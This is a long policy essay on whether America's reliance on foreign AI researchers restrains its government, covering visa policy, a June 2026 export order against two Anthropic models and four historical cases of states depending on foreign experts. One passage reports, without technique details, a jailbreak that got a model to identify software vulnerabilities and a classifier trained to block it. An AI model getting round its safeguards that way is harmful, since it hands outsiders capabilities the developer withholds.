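The warning reverses the argument from talent dependence, because a government that can refuse or delay visas has power over any lab that employs visa holders. The more visa holders a lab employs, the more it risks by publicly opposing the government, including on immigration. If labs keep quiet for this reason, officials will hear less about the shortage of researchers that was supposed to restrain them.

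### Limits the government chose and limits the courts imposed

Of the government's actions in this record, the exemption for students already in the United States looks most like deliberate restraint, since it protected the labs' main source of foreign recruits. But the exemption may have had a legal cause. Trump was using a power to restrict entry, and students already in the country do not need to enter. DHS proposed charging for those same students in August 2026, once it thought a different law gave it the authority.

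The 2025 proclamation also allowed the secretary of homeland security to exempt a person, a company or a whole industry in the national interest. DHS does not appear to have granted an exemption for AI research, which would have cost the Treasury almost nothing and would have been strong evidence for claim 3.

The wage-weighted draw is a limit the government chose, and it favours people like the labs' researchers, though it would favour a well-paid banker just as much. It reflects a preference for higher-paid workers, which is different from a concern for what foreign researchers think of the United States.

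Courts were the main restraint on these policies, stopping the $100,000 fee and the freeze on applicants from 39 countries. Their reasons concerned the power to tax, proper procedure and arbitrary decisions, none of which depends on how badly the country needs foreign scientists. Congress could still authorise a fee, and DHS is already trying to meet the procedural objection through formal rule-making. Researchers could therefore lose their current protection even if the labs needed them as much as before.

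On the narrow reading of claim 3, the record is mostly unfavourable. The government has kept routes open for researchers whose employers can pay, but it has been willing to make the country less attractive to students who might become the next generation of researchers. Newcomers also reacted most to hostile policies in the 1920s and during the China Initiative.

There is even less evidence for the wide reading, that the need for talent softens policy towards foreign states. Indians receive more H-1Bs than any other nationality, and Mekelburg reports that the fee and the mass postponement of visa appointments had unnerved many Indian professionals by the end of 2025. Trump extended the fee nine months later.

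## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic needed a government licence to let many of its foreign staff use its two most advanced models. Unlike the visa measures, this order affected people a frontier lab had already hired. It is the closest thing yet to a test of how a lab would manage without its foreign researchers, though not a very close one, because the researchers kept their jobs and could still use Anthropic's other models.

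### Deemed exports and the letter to Anthropic

The deemed-export rule covers controlled technology and source code. If an aerospace firm in Seattle lets an Indian engineer on a work visa read controlled design files, the law treats this as an export to India, and the firm may need a licence first. Chip makers, defence contractors and universities have worked under this rule for decades, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which argues for keeping foreign researchers in American labs.

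Anthropic's models had not been subject to export controls until the Commerce Department imposed them through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has often sent such letters to stop chip companies from supplying specific Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains.

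Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June 12 letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was much broader. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the central passage. Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before giving Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and Lutnick explicitly included deemed exports. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

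The order's legal basis was doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on a power to control emerging technologies and a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. That rule applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, but he used it to restrict people from every country. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its source code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training), as controlled technology. It had also advised companies three times since 2009 that using software over the internet is not an export. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order.

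The objection about internet access is stronger for customers than for Anthropic's staff. A customer only sends requests to a model and reads the answers, but some researchers at a lab handle the model's weights and source code, which are closer to what the deemed-export rule was written to cover.

The order did not cover permanent residents, though press reports often described it as a ban on all non-citizens. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reports, despite its title, that Andrej Karpathy, one of Anthropic's best-known researchers, had a green card and was exempt. A rumour had spread online that he could no longer use the company's models. The exemption for permanent residents could make a large difference. In the earlier, partly invented example of 100 researchers, 44 were not US citizens, but the order would have covered only 25. There seems to be no public figure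 for how many of Anthropic's roughly 3,000 employees the order covered.

### From launch to reversal

| Date | Event | Models Anthropic's foreign staff could legally use without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic launches both models | Both |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a licence, and Anthropic shuts both models down | Neither |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts selected users of Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 |
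| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls | Both |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards and released it to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, to defend computer systems.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday evening, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not bar. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

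On June 26, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed under the controls for four more days.

For those four days, a foreign researcher at Anthropic could legally use the version with fewer safeguards but not the one with more. This makes more sense if Commerce was worried that members of the public would get around Fable 5's safeguards than if it was worried mainly about Anthropic's staff.

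### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what had prompted the concern. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official said another company had reported a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that it wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

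The other company was Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with officials on the day of the order, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

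Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence, that the technique worked in a narrow set of cases, and that the flaws it exposed were minor and already known. The company later tested other models on the one vulnerability for which Fable 5 had shown how an attack would work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all of them could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

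If that is right, the order denied Chinese military intelligence very little that it could not already get from a Chinese model. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who received Amazon's findings from Anthropic, told the Financial Times that the administration "got it wrong". People close to the matter also told the newspaper that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch days earlier.

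None of this explains why the order had to cover Anthropic's employees. A jailbreak matters because it gives outsiders abilities the company is trying to withhold, but someone who works on the model may already be able to use a version without safeguards. In their reported statements, officials accused the company of carelessness but did not accuse its foreign staff of anything. The ban on those employees may have followed from the usual definition of an export, which includes releasing controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States (a "deemed export"). But officials had considered barring foreign researchers before.

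### The earlier proposal to bar foreign employees

On June 2, ten days before the letter, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of the most capable models before their release. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order, according to Just Security, citing The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*.

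Two other accounts are consistent with this one. A person close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that the industry had been working in recent days to make sure foreign researchers could keep developing the most advanced models. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which also draws on The Information, describes a message to OpenAI staff from Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer. He told them the company had made a strong case to the government that nobody can keep a lead in AI without recruiting top talent worldwide.

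This is probably the best American evidence for the narrow reading of claim 3, that a government will treat foreign researchers well if it needs them. It also supplies the link that Fordham found missing in Copeland's theory, because the companies that benefit from foreign researchers seem to have persuaded officials to drop a plan that would have hurt them. But Kwon was writing to worried employees and had a reason to stress how hard the company had fought for them. It is also unclear how seriously officials had taken the idea.

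The lobbying may have kept a ban out of the executive order, but that was weak protection, because Commerce still imposed one on a single lab by letter.

### What happened to research at Anthropic

No published account seems to measure the order's effect on Anthropic's research. The New York Times gives the fullest description of the mood inside the company, and two other outlets retell it. NDTV's *US order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused* reports that employees asked one another what to tell clients and whether the company could still go public that year. longform.social's *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them* (2026) adds that they said they were in a "holding pattern". Neither article mentions a delayed experiment or training run.

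Anthropic completed at least one technical project while the controls were in force. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model, and reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The lab could still do urgent work, but it has not said whether its foreign staff took part.

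It is also unclear whether American employees kept access to the models after the shutdown. If they lost it too, the order slowed both American and foreign staff, and comparing the two groups would not show how much the lab needed its foreign staff.

The episode was also too short to reveal much. If a quarter of the research staff were foreign persons and none of them worked for the full 18 days, the lab would have lost about 1.2 percent of its research time for the year (0.25 × 18/365). The real loss was almost certainly smaller, since those staff still had Anthropic's other models, unless the few people affected held up everyone else's work. The historical losses described earlier usually took years to appear.

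Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, thought a permanent rule for every lab might make developing frontier models illegal in practice, because so many foreigners work on them. This seems too strong, because permanent residents and citizens could continue the work. But a lab would have to reorganise its most important projects around immigration status, and it might lose people whose skills nobody else on the team had.

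Within hours of the shutdown, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would lead many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). There seem to have been no reports of such departures since. Most of the Chinese researchers Sheehan and Zhuang tracked stayed through years of worse treatment than losing access to two models for 18 days. Students deciding whether to come may have taken the episode more seriously, but their decisions will take longer to show up in the data.

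### The security case for limits

The June order was a poor response to a jailbreak, but there are good reasons to control who can use a lab's most advanced models. An employee might steal trade secrets for money or to help another country. A foreign government might also pressure an employee who is loyal to the lab, for example through relatives or a family business at home.

The case of Linwei Ding shows that the first danger is real. In March 2024 the US Justice Department charged Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked as a software engineer at Google, with stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had copied more than 500 confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with two companies in China. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026.

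Barring Ding from using Google's AI models would not have prevented this, because he took documents. Closer control over which files he could copy and checks on his outside business interests might have prevented it.

Access to the models also brings risks. Just Security points out that the models labs use internally are usually more capable and less restricted than the public versions. Someone testing whether an unreleased model can help build a biological weapon might receive an answer that is controlled information. The few people who can copy a model's weights could do even more damage, since a foreign lab that obtained the weights might be able to run the model.

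Nationality is a crude way to decide who poses these risks. The June order exempted Chinese citizens with green cards but covered British citizens on work visas. DW noted that it could also have stopped Anthropic's employees in Canada and the United Kingdom from using the models. A foreign government can bribe or threaten people in any of these groups, and Americans too.

### Technology control plans and vetting

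Companies in other industries already use technology control plans to employ foreigners around sensitive technology. A plan sets out who may see what and under which conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. A good plan lets most employees work normally and identifies the few who need a licence.

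Just Security proposes adapting these plans for frontier labs. The labs would have to log what employees ask internal models and what the models answer, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a stored file. Vetting would depend on how much harm an employee's access could do:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search for their names on government lists.
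- Those who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also face questions about travel, contacts and business ties abroad.
- The few who could move model weights or switch off safeguards would go through stricter checks, which for the most sensitive jobs would continue throughout their employment.

This approach has a precedent in the rules for military technology, where nationality alone does not always bar someone. Those rules allow some transfers if the employer has screened its staff for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there or continuing business ties.

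The plan would work less well for Chinese citizens. Existing exceptions let citizens of some partner countries receive certain controlled technology without a licence, but China has no comparable exception. A lab would have to apply for a separate licence for each Chinese employee and keep that person away from the controlled work while the application was pending. For military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, so labs would probably have to exclude them from some weapons-related tests.

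Screening people for foreign contacts can also put off the researchers a lab wants to keep. Many Chinese researchers regularly visit their parents in China, which a reviewer could see as a risk. Similar scrutiny during the China Initiative seems to have deterred some Chinese graduate students. Graded vetting should do much less damage than a ban, but some people would still see it as distrust.

State law is another obstacle. When a California employer hires an outside firm to run certain background investigations, it must tell the employee what the inquiry covers, get written consent and offer a copy of the report. An expert on economic espionage told the Senate that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not be shown to the person it concerns.

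The federal government may be able to help labs vet their staff. About a week before the letter to Anthropic, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which told the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies on protecting their most advanced models. It lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one option. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give labs only a recommendation about each person's access.

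This would give officials some influence over who works on a lab's best models. Anthropic had particular reason to be wary, because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk earlier that year. A lab that needed the government both to admit its researchers and to clear them for sensitive work would have even more to lose by opposing the government.

### Why the government lifted the controls

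Commerce ended the controls after Anthropic changed its safeguards and agreed to give the government earlier access to new models, share information about jailbreaks, assign staff to joint research and provide computing power for government tests.

Commercial pressure was also strong. Anthropic said Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) warned that lasting restrictions could harm the whole American AI industry, because the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers around the world adopting their best models. More than 150 security experts signed a letter asking the government to relent, partly because companies were using such models to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

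Both sides also had political reasons to settle. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed Anthropic's plan to go public. The administration wanted to be seen as helping American AI companies. A Commerce spokesman told Semafor that the department had worked to keep the country ahead in AI while protecting its security (*US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026).

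Foreign researchers may have been another reason. Commerce restored their access to Mythos 5 in its first concession, before it restored public access to Fable 5. But the same exemption covered foreign employees at more than 100 other organisations, including those that used Mythos 5 to protect their networks and had no part in building it. Commerce may have accepted that an organisation can't easily use a model if some of its staff are barred from it. In the passages of the June 26 letter that reporters have quoted, Lutnick wrote about safeguards and the risk of diversion, and did not mention a need for foreign talent.

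The reversal is therefore weak evidence that dependence on foreign researchers restrained the government. Officials were willing to cut off a leading lab's foreign staff with 90 minutes' notice, which suggests that keeping the researchers' goodwill was not a high priority that evening. They may have learned within two weeks that the ban was impractical, but they would have had many of the same reasons to end it even if every Anthropic researcher had been American.

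There is even less sign that the need for researchers softened policy towards other countries. The order applied to close allies as well as rivals, and the European Commission complained that such measures should not discriminate against partners. When Commerce first eased the controls, it approved American organisations and left foreign governments and companies waiting. The general public abroad regained access only when the controls ended.

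The settlement also did not protect foreign staff from another order. Lutnick wrote on June 26 that he could change the licence terms again, and the withdrawal four days later applied only to these two models. After the controls had ended, Just Security was still asking the government to publish a general framework so that labs would not have to infer the rules from letters to individual companies.

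The industry wanted a formal process too, but its representatives were wary of pressing for one. They feared that the White House might respond with export controls or other blunt measures, according to PYMNTS, which cites Politico. If that fear keeps companies quiet, it will weaken the lobbying that apparently kept a ban on foreign employees out of the executive order.

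## Past states that dismissed foreign experts or were cut off from them

The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, which is too short to show how a government treats foreign experts, or their home countries, once it no longer needs them. Four older cases cover a state's reliance on foreign experts from its start until after it ended.

| State that used the experts | Where they came from | How many | How the reliance ended |
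|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, from 1868 | Britain, Germany, France, the United States and elsewhere | 2,000 to 3,000 in government service | Japanese graduates took over their jobs |
| United States, 1943–1946 | Britain | Several dozen | The war ended and Congress restricted atomic information |
| China, 1950s | Soviet Union | About 1,400 when they left | Moscow recalled them |
| United States, 1935–1955 | China | One, Qian Xuesen | Washington detained him, then let him go |

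If claim 3 is right, each state should have treated its supplier with some care while it needed the experts.

### Meiji Japan

The Meiji government, which took power in 1868, wanted railways, telegraphs, shipyards and a modern army, but few Japanese knew how to build them. It hired foreigners, from senior advisers and professors to ordinary technicians. British engineers were especially important to the railways and lighthouses, and Germans taught much of the medicine.

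The government planned to replace them almost from the start. In 1870 it created a Ministry of Public Works on the advice of Edmund Morel, the British chief engineer of its railways. The ministry soon opened an engineering college in Tokyo with a largely British staff, and the college's graduates took over as the foreigners' contracts ran out. Japan also sent students abroad. Itō Hirobumi, one of the politicians behind the ministry, had studied in London. Foreign salaries were a heavy burden on the ministry's budget, and that was enough reason to replace the engineers quickly, regardless of how Japan viewed their home countries.

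When Japan relied most on foreigners, it tolerated treaties that exempted Western residents from its courts and limited its tariffs. It had no navy that could have resisted the Western powers, so this may not have been restraint. Britain agreed in 1894 to give up its courts in Japan and did so in 1899. By then, Japan had trained many engineers of its own.

Relations with Britain then improved, and the two countries became allies in 1902, largely because both were worried about Russia. Germany had also supplied many experts, but Japan attacked the German colony at Qingdao in 1914. Japan's later conduct followed its alliances and seems to have had little to do with its former need for teachers.

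A country that lacks engineers is usually weak in other ways too, and those weaknesses alone can make it cautious. Japan is therefore a poor guide to the United States, which would need foreign researchers while being stronger than the countries they came from.

### British scientists and the atomic bomb

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only 1 to 10 kilograms of pure uranium-235. Frisch had lost his post in Hamburg in the dismissals of 1933. Britain started an atomic bomb project in 1941 and pressed the Americans to take the idea seriously. By early 1943 the American project had overtaken the British one, and its leaders were telling their British colleagues much less than before.

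Churchill persuaded Roosevelt to reverse this. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 provided for "full and effective interchange of information and ideas" between the two countries in research and development. About two dozen scientists from the British mission then worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, and others joined American teams elsewhere. Peierls led a group working on the theory of implosion, the method used in the plutonium bomb.

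The consent clause is the largest concession in any of the four cases. It gave a foreign government a say over the most powerful weapon the United States would have, so it is the best support here for the wide reading of claim 3. But the two countries were fighting a war together, so Roosevelt had good reasons to keep Churchill happy even if no British scientist had come to New Mexico. Britain also probably needed the Americans more than the Americans needed its physicists, since it could hardly build the enormous plants within range of German bombers.

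In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments decided to end it. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, his successor, Harry Truman, signed a memorandum that November with the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King. It again called for "full and effective cooperation", according to a State Department history of the agreements.

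By May 1946 the three governments were arguing about what those words meant. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (1946) reported that Attlee had urged Mackenzie King to take a strong position on the question. Attlee also complained to Truman directly. His message, which appears in Papers Past's *Control of Atomic Weapons*, said that the United States would not make a new agreement, proceed on the basis of the old ones, or even continue the cooperation informally. On August 1, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, which barred the full exchange that Britain expected.

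American officials later cited the law as their reason. In June 1947 a British official told an American diplomat that people in his government felt the United States had not kept the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements. The diplomat replied that Congress had prohibited a full exchange, according to a State Department telegram. The law can't be the whole explanation, because the quarrel began at least three months before Truman signed it.

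The break had several other causes. DFAT's *Minutes of meeting of prime ministers* records that Attlee's government told the other Commonwealth prime ministers in 1946 that the Americans did not want a new bilateral deal to prejudice the United Nations talks on controlling atomic energy. Secrecy was also a growing worry. A Soviet defector in Canada had exposed a spy ring, and in March 1946 Britain arrested one of its own physicists, Alan Nunn May, for passing atomic secrets to Moscow.

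Congress also knew little about what Roosevelt had promised. It did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). The American copy of the Hyde Park paper had ended up in a file of naval documents, where nobody found it for years.

It is hard to say how much it mattered that the United States no longer needed British physicists, because the bomb and the war were finished within weeks of each other, and the need for a wartime ally ended at almost the same time. But if the administration had still needed the physicists, it would at least have had a reason to tell Congress about the agreement and ask for an exception.

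Britain kept trying, and in 1947 one of its diplomats, Roger Makins, asked for an exchange of personnel within the limits of American law, according to another State Department document. The two sides reached a narrower arrangement in January 1948. The Americans offered some technical information in return for more of the uranium from the Belgian Congo, which they had been sharing with Britain. Britain also gave up its right to be consulted about using the bomb. American officials gave more attention to the supply of raw material than to the supply of scientists, as they did in 2025 with China's rare-earth minerals.

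Full cooperation resumed only with the Mutual Defence Agreement of July 1958. Britain had tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957. It had useful designs to trade, and the United States could no longer keep it from getting nuclear weapons by withholding information. The Soviet launch of the first satellite in October 1957 had also made the American government more eager to pool research with its allies.

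### Soviet experts in China

China used Soviet experts in most branches of industry and science in the 1950s. Estimates of the number in its nuclear programme vary widely. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, report that 233 experts helped with the first stage of design and construction between July 1955 and the end of 1959. They also cite a former Chinese vice minister, who recalled more than 1,000 in his ministry alone, and a Russian count of 640 for the whole programme.

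Teaching was a large part of the experts' work. In May 1957 a team under the physicist Evgeny Vorobyev arrived at the Institute of Physics in Beijing, where it wrote courses, supervised experiments and helped finish a research reactor. The institute reportedly had about 60 nuclear physicists when Vorobyev arrived and 6,000 when he left in November 1959, though the second figure almost certainly includes technicians and other staff.

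Moscow limited what its experts could teach the Chinese. Those lecturing on the bomb had to keep to the Soviet design of 1951, and each could discuss only the part he was responsible for. Before Major General Aleksandr Savel'ev went to China in 1959 to train missile crews, his commander told him to talk only about equipment the Chinese already had. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the Chinese weapons programme, thought the Soviets wanted China to copy outdated models so that the Soviet Union could stay well ahead.

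The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first offered China nuclear help in 1954, for peaceful uses only. Shen and Xia argue that in return he wanted Mao Zedong's support in the struggle to succeed Stalin. In June 1957 he defeated rivals who had tried to remove him, and Mao quickly backed him. That October the Soviet Union agreed to help China build nuclear weapons and to supply a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints.

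If they are right, the stronger state was generous because it needed something from the weaker one, as claim 3 would predict, although Khrushchev needed political support rather than scientists. Their case rests mainly on the timing. An earlier historian, Victor Gobarev, attributed the offer to Khrushchev's belief in world socialist revolution and the importance of the alliance. Moscow also wanted China's backing for its disarmament proposals.

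China publicly supported Soviet disarmament proposals until the late 1950s, even as it worked towards its own bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*. China could please Moscow this way without slowing its own programme.

China's dependence on the Soviet Union did not make it careful on matters Mao cared about more. In the summer of 1958, Chinese forces shelled Jinmen, an island held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. The United States supported the Nationalists, so the shelling could have drawn the Soviet Union into a war. During the crisis, an American-made Sidewinder missile fell on Chinese territory without exploding. The Soviets asked to examine it, and the Chinese first ignored the request and then refused. When China handed the missile over months later, a crucial part of the guidance system was missing.

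China still needed much Soviet help at that point. It had no bomb design, its uranium enrichment plant was unfinished, and the promised teaching model had not arrived. Mao may have assumed that Khrushchev would not dare to end the aid, or he may have valued freedom to act on Taiwan more than Soviet help.

### The recall of 1960 and the Chinese bomb

Khrushchev first held back the teaching model. Soviet officials asked China to build a secure storeroom for it, then complained that the room was not secure enough. According to a later Russian account, the model sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year. On June 20, 1959, the Soviet leadership approved a letter suspending the delivery. The letter said that the talks on a nuclear test ban could collapse if Western governments found out, and that the two sides could decide what to do in two years.

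Shen and Xia think Khrushchev meant the letter as a warning and did not yet intend to end military aid. Soviet experts in other fields kept arriving that year. But the Chinese leadership decided to build the bomb without Soviet help, and named the project 596 after the date of the letter, June 1959.

The Soviet Union ordered a general recall of its experts from China in July 1960. In a note of July 18, the Soviet Embassy in Beijing (1960) complained that Chinese officials were pressing political tracts on the experts, ignoring their advice and spying on them. It said the experts were going home at their own request. Khrushchev (1960) gave the East German leadership much the same account that day in *Letter, Khrushchev to the Central Committee of The Socialist Unity Party*, and put the number of experts at about 1,500.

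The experts' own wishes were probably not the main reason they left. All the Soviet experts at the Institute of Atomic Energy had received recall orders in June. Eight at a nuclear design institute in Beijing got orders to leave on July 6, and five who were installing equipment at the enrichment plant in Lanzhou left two days later. By August 23, every Soviet expert in China's nuclear industry had gone home.

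The Chinese government had asked for the Soviet experts to stay. The Chinese Communist Party's *Letter Of The Central Committee Of The CPC Of February 29, 1964* (1964) lists 1,390 experts withdrawn, 343 contracts cancelled and 257 joint projects scrapped, all within a month. The Soviet and Chinese figures for the number of experts are close, although each side was trying to win the dispute.

The nuclear programme suffered badly at first. Of the 30 nuclear projects the Soviets had promised to help build, only nine were complete in September 1960, and nine others had to close because equipment and materials had not arrived. Chinese engineers often had to start again where they had not yet learned the key techniques. Even so, China tested a bomb on October 16, 1964, little more than five years after Premier Zhou Enlai had set a target of eight years. In Keohane and Nye's terms, China was very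 sensitive to losing the experts but proved much less vulnerable.

China had needed the Soviet experts. Shen and Xia believe it could not have tested an atomic bomb in 1964 without the earlier Soviet agreements. By the time the experts were recalled in 1960, they had already trained many of the people who replaced them, so a recall in 1957 would probably have done far more damage.

Some of the experts may also have had little to do by then. *Soviet and Chinese Comrades Look Back at the Friendship Decade* describes many as abandoned by colleagues busy with political campaigns. For years before the recall, China's leaders had been thinking about doing without foreign help. According to the Wilson Center, Liu Shaoqi, one of the most senior, asked the Soviet ambassador in November 1956 whether the advisers should go home, although he wanted to keep the technical specialists.

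Relations grew much worse after 1960, with public attacks from both sides. But the quarrel was well under way by 1958 and led to the recall, which suggests that the later hostility was not a case of a state losing its restraint once it had nothing more to gain.

### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935 to study aeronautics. He earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory there, and did secret rocket research for the American military during the Second World War. He was a Chinese citizen throughout, but this was not much of an obstacle because the United States was short of rocket scientists and China was its ally.

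In 1949 Qian applied for American citizenship. In June 1950 he lost his security clearance over allegations that he had belonged to the Communist Party, which he denied. He decided to go back to China, but officials detained him and then confined him to the Los Angeles area for years. The government was trying to deport him as a communist while refusing to let him leave because of what he knew.

China got Qian back by bargaining. In August 1955, American and Chinese ambassadors began talks in Geneva about returning each other's citizens. China had just released eleven captured American airmen. Qian sailed in September, and by October 1956 he was running China's new missile research academy.

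Qian was certainly important to China's missile programme, but the Soviet Union also sent missiles, blueprints and instructors. The common American account, in which the United States gave its rival the programme, is therefore incomplete. The first 103 Soviet instructors came with two trainloads of equipment at the end of 1957, and within seven months 1,357 Chinese soldiers had learned to use it. China launched its first short-range ballistic missile in November 1960. Nobody can say how much later the launch would have been if Qian had stayed in California.

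The United States lost much less than China gained. America had many other rocket engineers, including the Germans brought over after the war, so officials could treat Qian harshly without putting the whole programme at risk. They held him against his will to keep his knowledge from China, which is nearly the opposite of the restraint that claim 3 predicts.

Fear of domestic communism explains his treatment better than any judgement about whether the country needed him. His troubles began months before Chinese troops entered the Korean War, but the war gave officials a much stronger reason to keep him from leaving.

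Mao's government was meanwhile trying to bring home scientists who had trained in Europe and the United States, according to the Nuclear Museum. It could offer them posts and appeal to their patriotism. Qian had been preparing to become an American citizen a year before he tried to leave, so the American government's own actions did much to persuade him to go.

### Promises made while a state needs help

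Roosevelt's promise at Hyde Park lasted 23 months, if the McMahon Act marks its end, and Khrushchev's promise of a teaching model lasted 20. By the time each promise failed, the side that made it already had most of what it wanted. British scientists had helped finish the bomb, and Mao had supported Khrushchev when he needed it. Keeping the promise would have brought new burdens and few new benefits.

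An American government that promised India or Britain a share in the benefits of AI, in exchange for a steady supply of researchers, would face the same temptation. The researchers would do their work first, and if automated AI research then made them unnecessary, the government would have to keep its promise just when it had least to gain from doing so. Indian or British officials could foresee this, so they would have reason to ask for compensation in advance.

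How a government makes a promise probably affects how long the promise lasts. Roosevelt kept his agreements with Churchill secret from Congress, which later overrode them. The 1958 agreement, which is still in force, rested on a change in American law, and each side kept getting something useful from the other. A public agreement that delivers its benefits gradually should be harder to abandon than a private understanding between two leaders, though one lasting agreement between close allies is weak evidence for this.

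Meiji Japan promised its foreign experts very little. It hired most of them for fixed terms and paid them well, so it could let them go without breaking its word. Frontier labs can do the same for individual researchers with high pay, but those salaries don't give the researchers' home governments anything.

### Withdrawal as pressure

Before Moscow withdrew its experts from China, it twice proposed to bring them home, around the end of 1956 and again in 1958. Khrushchev told the East Germans that the Chinese government asked both times for them to stay. China therefore valued the experts, and a threat to remove them could have given Moscow some leverage. There is no sign that Khrushchev obtained anything in return for leaving them there.

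When Khrushchev finally withdrew the Soviet experts from China, he gained nothing and lost his means of influence. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the earlier decision to withhold the bomb model a blunder, because it came too late to stop the Chinese programme and left Moscow without leverage. By the end of 1963 the Soviet leadership was offering to send experts again. The Chinese Communist Party refused, accusing Moscow of using experts to exert "political pressure", and offered to send Chinese experts to the Soviet Union instead.

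The Philippines had much more success with Kuwait in 2018, when it obtained an agreement about three months after banning new departures of workers to the country. It asked for better treatment of domestic workers, which the Kuwaiti state could easily grant, whereas Khrushchev wanted Mao to change his policy on war, Taiwan and communist doctrine. China had also spent years training people to replace the Soviet experts, while Kuwait was training no one to replace the Filipino workers. A sending country today might therefore win easier visas for its researchers by threatening to keep them at home, but it would have far less chance of changing American foreign policy.

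The other cases add little evidence that a government can put pressure on another country by calling its experts home. Britain could not use its scientists to pressure the American government once the atomic bomb was finished. Japan hired from so many countries that no single government could have stopped its modernisation by calling its citizens home. China recovered Qian by trading for him while the American government was preventing him from leaving.

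### How far these cases apply to AI

These four cases can't show how often needing foreign experts restrains a state, because they were chosen as cases in which the reliance ended. Like Copeland's list of crises, which Fordham criticised, they leave out the long quiet periods in which claim 3 would apply. Three of the four also involved weapons programmes, where governments care more about secrecy than they do in most research.

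The cases can still rule out the strongest version of the claim, that needing foreign experts guarantees restraint. China badly needed Soviet experts in 1958 and provoked Moscow anyway. Need may still make restraint more likely. The consent clause of 1943 is an example of what a state may concede when it wants a partner's help, but it came from a wartime alliance and disappeared in 1948.

Foreign researchers in American AI labs differ from these experts mainly in that they came by choice and many settle, some becoming citizens. No foreign government could therefore order them all home within weeks, as Moscow did.

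A researcher who has become an American citizen still counts as foreign-born, but the country no longer depends on a visa or another government's goodwill to keep that person. This makes the labs safer, though it also weakens the argument that the labs' needs restrain Washington.

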